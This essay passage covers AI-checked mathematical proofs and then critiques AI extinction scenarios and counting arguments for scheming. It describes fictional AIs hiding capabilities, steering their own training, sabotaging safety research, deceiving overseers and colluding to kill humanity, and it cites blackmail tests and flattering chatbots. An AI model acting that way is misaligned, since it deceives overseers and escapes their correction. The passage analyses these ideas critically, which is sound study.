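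On the same day, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mathematicians could read Masullo's proof, unlike Alpöge's, but they had much less reason to trust it.

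Mathematicians have made some progress since. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The guide reduces the problem to thirteen statements in classical terms but proves none of them outright. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated atlas of the argument, divides it into fourteen components. Most of the difficulty lies in one estimate about prime numbers, and fairly well-understood steps lead from that estimate to the hypothesis. By 25 November there was a shortened proof in Lean, lsernau's *grh-lean*. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

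Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians had an outline of the argument and had followed parts of it, but nobody had read all of it. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the argument's ideas to take years. It may take less time because AI systems can also help, but it is too early to tell.

Nobody has yet found an idea in the proof that humans seem unable to learn. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes that as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares it to Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by searching further ahead than any human could. If this is right, the proof is hard to understand because it is long and combines many fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, and few people know all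 of that.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. A result about fluid flow, with a proof that people can read, ranks highest, and the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ranks lowest. The ranking has little to do with certainty, since both proofs have been checked in Lean.

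### What people can do with a result they don't understand

Mathematicians can still do a lot with a theorem whose proof they have checked but don't understand. Yates points out that they had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". These all became theorems at once, whether or not anyone understood the proof.

Something similar happened in optimisation in late November, when OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions. You can get from any corner of a cube to any other along at most three edges. The conjecture was that a single polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and faces limits how many edges you need for any polytope.

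When writing *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts had not looked at the disproof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. Huiberts could still work out what it meant for the simplex method, a standard way to solve optimisation problems. The textbook form of the method moves from corner to corner along the edges, so it can't always be fast if the shortest route is sometimes extremely long. Combined with Huiberts's earlier work, the disproof also shows that slightly changing the problem's limits, a trick programmers use in practice, provably speeds the method up.

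The mathematician Kalai, who led an online collaboration that tried to settle the problem in 2010, wrote in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) that he was especially happy about the result. One of the experts discussing it by email was planning an online seminar to study the new work.

Philosophers have objected to treating such results as complete. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians value a proof partly because they can grasp its ideas, share them and use them to develop the subject. In principle, people can also check such a proof themselves, without trusting anyone. This is a persuasive account of what mathematicians want, and a 60,000-page proof has so far provided very little of it. But "empty" is too strong for a result that made hundreds of conditional theorems unconditional.

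### Why plans are harder to check than proofs

If people can rely on a theorem without understanding its proof, perhaps they could rely on a superintelligence's plan in the same way. They would ask for a proof that the plan is good and have a machine check it. This would work only if someone could write down what "good" means.

The Riemann hypothesis was an ideal case because mathematicians had agreed on what it meant for over a century, and its formal version was already in a library that experts had checked. This is unusual even in mathematics. AI systems have also produced a Lean proof of a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of symmetry, and a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to understand the statement. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the strangest of these building blocks. For a plan to end a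 war or run an economy, there is no agreed statement of what the plan should achieve.

A statement can also be correct and leave out something important. Suppose people asked for a plan with a proof that nobody would have malaria in ten years. A plan that killed everyone would meet this condition, and a kernel would accept the proof. People could add that the plan must not cause any deaths, but then they would have to define "cause", and they would still have left out everything else they care about. Melo and colleagues had the same problem with their filter for harmful outputs.

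As Langley points out, only the existence of a proof matters in mathematics, because a strange or ugly proof does no damage. The point doesn't apply to plans, because their steps affect people, who care how a plan reaches its goal as well as whether it does.

Rubinstein found that the Riemann theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, but a proof about malaria would also have to assume facts about mosquitoes, drugs and human behaviour, which a kernel can't check. If one of those assumptions were wrong, the plan could fail even if the proof were valid.

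Proof checkers could still help with parts of a plan. For example, people can specify exactly that a compression program must give back the original file when it unpacks a compressed one. Engineers proved that a small operating-system kernel called seL4 meets its specification, although, as Langley notes, they spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the software. AI greatly reduces the work such proofs take. A superintelligence could write the software for a power station and prove that it never lets the pressure rise above a given limit. People would then know one useful fact about the station, but they would still have to decide whether they wanted it built.

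### Clear goals and nothing to hide

Games and proofs are also a favourable sample because people set all of the problems. They wrote the rules of chess and Go, and they asked whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, so they knew what success would look like. People may find it harder to understand a system that pursues its own questions.

The mathematical systems also learned from human mathematics, so it isn't surprising that their proofs use ideas that humans know. A system that developed mathematics on its own might use very different ones. AlphaZero is better evidence because it learned without human games, but chess has a small board and simple rules. Understanding also depends on the time available. Mathematicians could spend years studying a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if they needed to, because no urgent decision depends on it.

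AlphaZero had learned only to win, so its training gave it no incentive to mislead the grandmasters, and a false idea about chess would have made it lose games. Lean can check a proof without trusting its author, because its kernel rejects any invalid step. The Lean and Mathlib communities even ran their checks on an inert copy of the Riemann proof, in case the original code contained something malicious.

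Explanations don't have this protection. Rubinstein wrote the guide to the Riemann proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Huiberts relied on an AI system for the size of the smallest polytope in the Hirsch disproof. Torres also describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. People who read the written proof were therefore not studying the one Lean had checked.

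In mathematics, people can compare an explanation with the certified code and correct any mismatch. If a superintelligence explained a plan, people would have no certified version to compare the explanation with, and they would be relying on that explanation to decide whether to trust the superintelligence.

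## Can anyone describe how an inscrutable system would destroy humanity?

In Vernor Vinge's early story "Bookworm, Run!", scientists have artificially increased a chimpanzee's intelligence. Vinge thought the important story would be the sequel, about the first human with artificially increased intelligence, but he never wrote it. He had once sent something similar to the science-fiction editor John Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital quotes the moral Vinge drew, that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or write about them only when they are children or in disguise.

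In a later essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". But he still predicted that machines smarter than people would not be humans' tools, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Someone who predicts that AI will wipe out humanity can hardly avoid describing what a superintelligence would do, because it would do the killing. Critics can therefore argue that this person must give up either the claim that a superintelligence is beyond human understanding or the description of its plans, since nobody can justifiably describe the plans of something beyond their understanding.

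Both halves of the dilemma make the same claim, that no one can give a narrative about a system that is beyond understanding. Whether this is true depends on what people can't understand about the system. They can write about a mind without knowing how it works, as novelists do without knowing any neuroscience. If they can't predict what the system will do, they can still describe one thing it might do. If they don't know its goals, they can assume some and work out what might follow. Even if they could never grasp its reasons, they might be able to describe events from the outside. Conitzer's ants could have told a story in which more and more anteaters kept arriving, even though they could not have told one about anteater farms.

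### Sable

The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a story about an AI called Sable. A company called Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours and gives it hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Sable reasons mostly in lists of numbers instead of words. If each list counted as one English word, a human would need fourteen thousand years to think that many words.

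AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario…*, which compares the book with a video version of the story, quotes many of the main steps in the plot. Sable's thinking changes so much during the sixteen hours that a safeguard which worked on earlier models fails to raise the alarm. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but chooses not to, because a proof would attract attention. (The first AI known to have found one, in November 2026, attracted a lot of attention.) It solves a few of the other problems in a way that should make the next day's training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and replace a smaller model's weights with ones Sable prefers. Sable also builds a specialised AI for biomedicine. There is a global pandemic in several waves, and the story ends in human extinction.

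Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that this scenario "isn't a prediction". Each of their choices may seem plausible, but a few choices together are enough to make the whole path very unlikely. Under *Why did you pick this setup?*, they call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because they expect the real future to contain strange details that would make a story hard to believe. For example, someone describing social media or obesity to a listener in 1925 would first have to change the listener's whole picture of the world.

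They also chose a plot that people could follow. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they call it "especially slow and comprehensible" compared with other plausible scenarios. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, then skipped most of the middle of the story, but they thought readers would find this less believable.

This is a good answer to the dilemma, because the story's writers don't claim to know what a superintelligence would do. But they gave up some realism to make the story plausible, so readers shouldn't treat its plausibility as evidence that anything like it will happen.

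They make a stronger claim about the ending, which the book's website describes as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". People can use physics to work out what a superintelligence could not do, and perhaps some of what it could do, but not what it would choose to do.

### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, tells a longer story. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit in Berkeley, published it in April 2025. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs that speed up its own research. The company's researchers find signs that one of these AIs, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

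In the "race" ending, Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the US government. It persuades the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs persuade their government that America is doing the same. Both countries let AIs run huge new industrial zones. The American and Chinese AIs secretly reach an agreement and produce a joint successor, Consensus-1, which in mid-2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

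*AI 2027* claims more for its story than Yudkowsky and Soares do for Sable. It calls the story a "best guess" and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". It describes the task as impossible, like predicting how a third world war would go, but still worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes *AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, as predicting AIs that are better than humans at everything by around the end of 2027. The preface to the printed edition of *AI 2027* concedes that "much of this is guesswork".

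The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, is unusually clear about where in the story it stops being confident. Up to 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. The group's *About Us* page says that April 2027 is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The extermination comes more than three years later. By October 2027, the group is guessing the strategy of AIs that are better than the best humans at most things, which it compares to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player. It accepts Vinge's principle but describes a strategy anyway, because just saying that the AI would be clever enough to win would have lost much of the value of the work. When the group announced its first project, it said the whole point was to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions such as doom.

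The project has also run more than 30 exercises in which people act out what happens after April 2027, and every one has been different. Sometimes the AI follows human intentions and sometimes it doesn't, and a few exercises have ended in world war. Human players are a poor substitute for a superintelligence, but these results give some reason to doubt that events after April 2027 would lead to the same outcome in every case.

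A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year for the technology to arrive. Their median dates, by which they thought it was as likely as not to arrive, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The AI Futures Project published a longer clarification on its blog in January 2026, graded the predictions for 2025 in February, and gave new dates in April. It also published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an alternative scenario in which OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it.

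Even the most likely course of events can be very unlikely. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and you toss it twenty times. The most likely sequence is twenty heads, because heads is the better guess for every toss, but its chance is only 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000. It is also atypical, since most runs of twenty tosses include about eight tails. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their story by repeatedly asking what would happen next. If they chose the most likely event each time, their story is like the run of twenty heads, with far fewer surprises than the real future will have.

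### How to write a character cleverer than yourself

Writers can partly get around Campbell's objection. Arbital lists three methods from Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters. An author can plant something useful in an early chapter for the character to find later, choose only puzzles the character can solve, and declare that an idea that sounds brilliant works.

The science-fiction writer Larry Niven noticed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes it easier to write about a mind that is faster than yours than one that is better. Both doom narratives rely heavily on speed and numbers. At one point in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 consists of 300,000 researchers who think at 60 times human speed, which equals the thinking of 18 million people at normal speed. Readers can imagine this without imagining any thought that a human couldn't have.

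Kokotajlo and colleagues also partly follow Vinge's advice to keep superhuman characters offstage. They write that Agent-5 gives officials extremely compelling advice and describe its effect on them, but they don't try to write advice that no human could have thought of.

Declaring that an idea works causes trouble in a forecast. If a novelist says that a virus infects almost everyone before anybody notices, it does. In reality, many clever plans fail for reasons nobody thought of, and a story can't show whether this one would fail.

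### Miracles and omniscience

The geneticist Preston Estep made this kind of complaint in an October 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He compared their argument to the cartoon in which a scientist's blackboard calculation includes the step "then a miracle occurs".

The comparison is fair wherever "it is superintelligent" is the only explanation for how something happens. But people sometimes have good grounds for predicting success without knowing the method. A beginner who says that Stockfish will somehow find a way to beat them isn't appealing to a miracle, because Stockfish has beaten a great many people. No AI has a similar record of defeating humanity, so anyone who says that an AI would somehow find a way needs other grounds for the prediction.

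The psychologist Steven Pinker has a different complaint, that most of these scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser that uses human bodies as raw material. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* in an engaging style, challenged him to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but repeated the complaint there.

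Pinker first argues that people who tell such stories treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extend from animals to humans to AI and finally to omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment. If he is right, writers can't justify each new step in the plot by making the AI more intelligent.

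In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point they will exceed humans. He adds that models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and that psychologists find a similar general factor when they compare animal species. Pinker had doubted at several stages that AI would improve much further, and Alexander is right that it did.

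This is a good reply to the claim that one system can't be generally more intelligent than another, but it doesn't settle how much a very intelligent system could achieve without experiments. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes the risk very seriously but agrees with Pinker that experiments matter. He argues that even someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power could not work out what the human body is like, because that depends on accidents of evolution that people have to observe. He does expect a superintelligence to discover a great deal by thinking in fields where accurate theories already exist.

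Pinker's point is therefore a serious problem for a story in which an AI designs a perfect plague just by thinking. It is less of a problem for the race ending, in which AIs run laboratories and factories for about two years before they attack and are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

In November, Pinker (2026) began a second essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, by quoting the passage from *AI 2027* in which Consensus-1 kills everyone. He stressed that this was a forecast and "not just a thought experiment", and noted that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker is right that *AI 2027* was presented as a forecast, so calling it an illustration can't answer every criticism. But Alexander could believe in a one-in-five risk of extinction while giving this particular plot almost no chance.

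A scenario can also sound preposterous and still be possible. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. But Nielsen also points out that when Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could tell him which materials would work and how the reaction would run away, rather than relying on a feeling. Nobody can yet give such an account of how a superintelligence would kill everyone, so Nielsen thinks it is reasonable for sceptics to ask for one.

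### Plans that people can imagine

Supporters of the scenarios reply that a plan humans can think of sets a minimum for what a smarter agent could do. If a club player can see a way to force checkmate in three moves, a grandmaster in the same position can do at least as well. *AI 2027* applies this reasoning to persuasion, without claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Its Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying, and *AI 2027* says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist.

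A plan that a human can describe sets a minimum for what a superintelligence could do only if the plan would succeed. A club chess player can check a forced checkmate by going through every reply, but nobody can check every way that people might respond to a plague or a suspicious AI. Even if the plan would fail, a superintelligence might have a better one.

Nielsen gives a version of the same idea as one of three "persuasion paradoxes". He writes that any path to extinction that people can describe in detail doesn't, by definition, require superhuman intelligence. This is slightly too strong, since describing a plan can take much less ability than carrying it out. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe an AI that manages the work of 300,000 researchers, which no human could do. Carrying out the plan they invented might therefore take far more than human intelligence.

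He adds that Vinge's wall is not completely opaque. A superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Writers can therefore rule out some plots, even if they can't tell which of the others is right.

In another of his paradoxes, Nielsen argues that the most direct way to prove extinction is possible would be to describe a detailed and workable route to it, but publishing that description would create the danger it described. His example is a set of instructions that would let almost anyone cheaply build an antimatter bomb. He says vagueness about such things is "something to celebrate and preserve".

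That is a good reason not to publish the design of a virus, but it doesn't justify being vague about everything else, such as why a company would keep using an AI it suspected, or how an AI could gain control of factories without anyone stopping it. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe both at length, and neither description seems useful to a terrorist. Even if there is a good reason to leave out a dangerous step, readers who haven't seen it have no evidence that it works.

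Nielsen's remaining paradox is that a strong enough argument for the danger would probably lead people to prevent it. For the same reason, people may be able to block a plan they can describe. If everyone expected an AI to release a virus from a commercial laboratory, governments could put guards and inspectors in those laboratories. A superintelligence might then find another route, so supporters of the scenarios need to argue that many routes exist.

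### Ten steps or ten routes

Yudkowsky and Soares say that there are many routes to extinction. In their view, an outcome is easy to predict when almost all paths lead to it, even if nobody can say which path the world will take. They would have liked to tell ten stories or a hundred, but didn't have the space. Whether extinction can be predicted this way, without knowing the steps, depends on what a superintelligence would want. But a good deal of the disagreement arises because each added step makes a particular story less likely, while each added route makes the outcome more likely.

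Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, and all ten have to happen for the story to be true. The chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the story is more likely to be false than true even though each step is very likely.

Suppose instead that there are ten independent routes to extinction, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening. The chance of avoiding each one is 0.95, so the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The chance that at least one happens is therefore about 0.40, slightly higher than the risk from ten likely steps.

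Neither calculation uses any facts about AI. A critic can lower the first figure to 0.12 by thinking of ten more steps with the same odds, and a pessimist can raise the second to 0.64 by thinking of ten more routes. People can also apply the first calculation to survival instead of doom. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the paths to a good future as "narrow and fragile". If survival requires ten things to go right, each with a 90 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 0.35 and the risk is 0.65.

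Both descriptions can be true at once, because every route has steps. If each of ten routes has ten steps, and each step has a 74 per cent chance, then each route has about a 5 per cent chance and the total risk is again about 0.40. So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently say that the Sable story is very unlikely but extinction is not. However, they have told only one of the stories, so readers estimating the total risk also need a reason to think that the other routes exist and have similar odds.

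All of these figures assume independence, which is doubtful in both cases. The steps of a single plan tend to succeed or fail together, because an AI that can take over a company's computers without anyone noticing is probably good at other difficult things too. But an early step can also make later ones less likely to succeed, if it alarms people and they become more careful.

The routes also share causes. For example, all ten might require an AI that works against people. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone builds such an AI, and that each route would then have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 40 per cent to just under 10 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody builds such an AI and all the routes fail.

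The same individual odds can therefore give very different totals:

| How the events are related | Ten required steps at 0.9 each | Ten routes at 0.05 each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| All happen together or not at all | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| At most one step fails, or at most one route succeeds | 0 | 0.50 |

When events are positively correlated, someone who treats them as independent will tend to underestimate the chance that every step in a long story happens, and overestimate the chance that at least one of many routes leads to disaster.

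Forecasters can avoid assuming that the steps are independent by estimating the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, and then multiplying. But these estimates get harder as the scenario goes on. For the tenth step, forecasters have to imagine a world in which nine extraordinary things have already happened and judge what a superintelligence would do there.

### Which stories survive the dilemma

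Because of this dilemma, a specific plot about a totally inscrutable system, such as the one Kevin Warwick imagined, can't be justified. Nobody has any basis for saying that the system would release a virus. Calling the plot an illustration doesn't help, because an illustration has to be a reasonable example of what the system might do, and nobody could recognise one if the system were totally inscrutable.

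The AIs in *AI 2027* are only partly inscrutable. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when its makers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. Their probes also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. When people ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it *pretends* that the research is too complicated for humans, because a clear explanation might help them control it. Humanity loses in this story mainly because a committee sees suggestive evidence and carries on. That plot requires a system that people only partly understand, so the story can describe it without contradiction.

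The objection still has some force against the later chapters as a forecast. By 2030 the AIs in the story are far beyond human ability, and the story is, by its own account, guesswork from long before that point. A reader can take the early chapters seriously as predictions and give very little weight to the spray and the drones.

The objection is weak against Sable, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim only partial inscrutability and offer only an example. But an example gives their argument little support. One stated purpose of AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), which collected stories about the future of AI, was to check that abstract views have plausible concrete versions. If nobody could write a believable story in which AI destroys humanity, that would count against the abstract argument. People have now written several, so the argument has passed a fairly easy test.

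Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. They say such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. But they judge what is unrealistic using the arguments in the first part of their book, so the exercise can't independently support those arguments. They say themselves that their case depends on the first part.

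Detailed stories are more useful for finding exactly where people disagree. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* discusses a proposal that individuals should have their own AIs, running on their own machines and explicitly loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. People can argue about that assumption, which concerns what researchers will learn, without knowing how Agent-5 would think.

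## Can extinction be predicted without predicting the steps?

It may be possible to predict extinction without predicting the steps, but only for someone who knows something about what the system would want or how training would shape it. Yudkowsky and Soares can call the Sable story a mere example because they think their forecast doesn't depend on a particular sequence of events. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their forecast, that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI, as the "one easy call" about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute likewise writes that predicting the specifics of what a superintelligence would do "seems impossible today", but that this is no reason for optimism, because most of the goals it could have would be very bad for people.

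### "Either I win or I don't"

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". These two claims seem to conflict, because if nobody can predict the preferences, it is unclear how anyone can be so sure they won't match ours. *IABIED Book Review* (2026) raises this puzzle and answers it by comparing the prediction to one about a lottery, where you can't predict the winning numbers but can be very confident that they won't be yours.

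Yudkowsky had used the same comparison in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008). A reporter covering a new Australian lottery asked a man in the street about his chances of winning. "Fifty-fifty," he said, "either I win or I don't." He gave the two outcomes equal odds because they sounded equally simple. But if players pick six numbers out of 49, his ticket wins with only one of 13,983,816 possible combinations.

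Yudkowsky calls "you won't win the lottery" an antiprediction, a claim that sounds like a confident forecast but only rules out a tiny set of possibilities that people pay too much attention to. He gives the example of aliens on television, who tend to have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humour" sounds oddly specific only because everyone we know has one. Goals that are good for humans may be a tiny part of all the goals a mind could have, in which case expecting a superintelligence to have other goals is also an antiprediction.

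One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that it is reasonable to expect humour in aliens, because useful traits tend to recur. Rhyme, for example, looks like a human quirk, but it makes poems easier to remember. Another reader replied that a mind that lived alone would have no use for humour. Both were asking what kind of process had produced the mind, which is the right question. People can work out the odds of a lottery by counting tickets because they know that the draw gives every combination the same chance.

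### How to divide up the possibilities

Without that knowledge, the answer can depend on how you choose to count. Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows this by accident. He considers how long an AI might take to go from below human ability to far above it. He points out that human timescales aren't special on a scale that runs from the shortest time in physics to the age of the universe, with each step ten times longer than the last. Times shorter than a week take up about 80 per cent of that scale, but only about one part in 700 billion of an ordinary scale of seconds. Someone who spread their belief evenly over the first scale would therefore expect an extremely fast change, and someone who did the same with the second would rule it out. Yudkowsky admits that his version of the argument is "pretty naive".

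*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point about goals, using a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find how likely a random straight line drawn from one side of a circle to the other is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners touch the circle. If you pick the line's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, the answer is 1/2. If you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and the puzzle doesn't specify which method to use.

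A reader replied that there may be many ways to divide up the possible minds, but in almost all of them, minds that value human happiness get a small share. This is a good reply, since Bertrand's three answers differ by only a factor of two, and friendly goals could be rare on any sensible count. The post's writer answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. But evolution has made plenty of clever animals with legs. A process can reliably produce something extremely rare among the possibilities, so people also need to know what the process selects for.

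The writer also thought that AI companies would probably select against an AI that wanted to spend all its time making anime cat-girls. This judgement relies on knowing something about how developers train AI. The reader asked whether someone without that knowledge should give even odds that a superintelligence would spend its time this way. The writer said that knowing so little about the process is a reason not to assign even odds.

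### A parody about addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues against using counting to predict scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power later. The counting argument comes from a report by Carlsmith, who had reservations about it. The argument is that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well in training, because good behaviour would get it released, while an AI that isn't scheming would need one of a few particular goals to do equally well. There would therefore be many more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training would probably produce a schemer.

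Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add. Caballero and colleagues trained one on 992 problems in which it had to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of rules that get all 992 training problems right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which has more than 430 million digits. Only about one in 20,000 of these rules gives the right answer to any particular new problem, and almost none of them gets even half of the new problems right. By counting, the network should have memorised the training problems and failed at everything else. In fact it learned to solve new ones.

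Tom Goldstein and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that bad networks can't exist. They deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks were often very similar to the good ones that ordinary training finds, and training could have produced them but doesn't.

In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the parody wrongly counts each rule once, when a network can carry out a simple rule in a huge number of ways. Suppose a network can store 1,000 bits. If the rule for addition takes up 100 of them, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 versions of the network can add. If memorising the training problems takes 600 bits, only 400 are left over, so 2^400 versions memorise. The networks that can add are therefore 2^500 times as common. Counting this way, we would expect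 networks to learn general rules, as they do.

This makes counting workable again, but it changes what people have to count. The new method favours whatever takes up the least space in a network, and nobody knows whether helpfulness takes up more space than the alternatives. In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argued that it probably does. His reasons were that "have some goal or other" is a shorter instruction than "have the goal of being helpful", and that a clever enough schemer with any goal would give the right answers in training. But he accepted that deception takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and that this is at least slight evidence against scheming. Hubinger said he had no "airtight mathematical argument" that deception was likely.

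Belrose and Pope's parody doesn't support their estimate that the chance of scheming emerging by itself is "perhaps 0.1% or less". If counting provides no evidence, rejecting it leaves them without an estimate, and a very low estimate needs evidence just as a high one does. They offer some evidence, but only briefly. For example, networks tend to learn rules whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices some subtle sign that it could escape.

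A video-game experiment described in *IABIED Book Review* is more informative than either count. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it, so it had learned a goal they didn't intend. But a reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that putting the coin in a random place in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this. The AI then learned the intended goal, even though an astronomical number of crazy goals would still have fitted the training. The researchers could make this fix because they knew which feature of the game was misleading the AI.

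### Squirrels and taste buds

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theory about training as well as on counting. They think training produces drives that lead to good results during training and to something else afterwards. In an answer on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that people have trained to paint a barn red. It might end up liking red barns, or it might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. Any of these drives would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a much cleverer AI with other options.

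Yudkowsky and Soares take their main evidence from evolution. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they write that squirrels hoard nuts because they want to, and probably don't know that the nuts will feed them in winter. Evolution could produce that urge more easily than it could produce a squirrel that understood winter. Humans like sugar for a similar reason, and now eat food that is bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think training takes similar shortcuts, and cite chatbots that flatter people. Developers rewarded answers that users liked, and the chatbots seem to have acquired an urge to please even when flattery does harm.

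Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay a dollar to have a million children born the next year each carry one of their chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of having 21,739 children. About 49 per cent of the more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers not to take the poll too seriously, but it does illustrate how little people care about what evolution selected them for.

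*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the argument from evolution is an analogy, not a theory anyone can test. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that nobody supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, run clever tests and make changes. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, identifies a more important difference. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. AI models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on from a vast amount of human writing, and training can build on those. An AI can understand honesty without being honest, but developers are at least in a better position than evolution was.

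The behaviour of today's models is also evidence, though people disagree about what it shows. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the models are mostly helpful, but say the unusual cases are more revealing, such as the tests in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. Carlsmith replies that people who learn from the bad cases should also learn from the good ones, including the many times models behave well in situations their training didn't cover. He also thinks that when models have misbehaved, it has mostly been for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, rather than for strange goals of their own. That is some evidence against the claim that their goals are almost certain to be alien, though he still finds it plausible that their motives are quite strange underneath.

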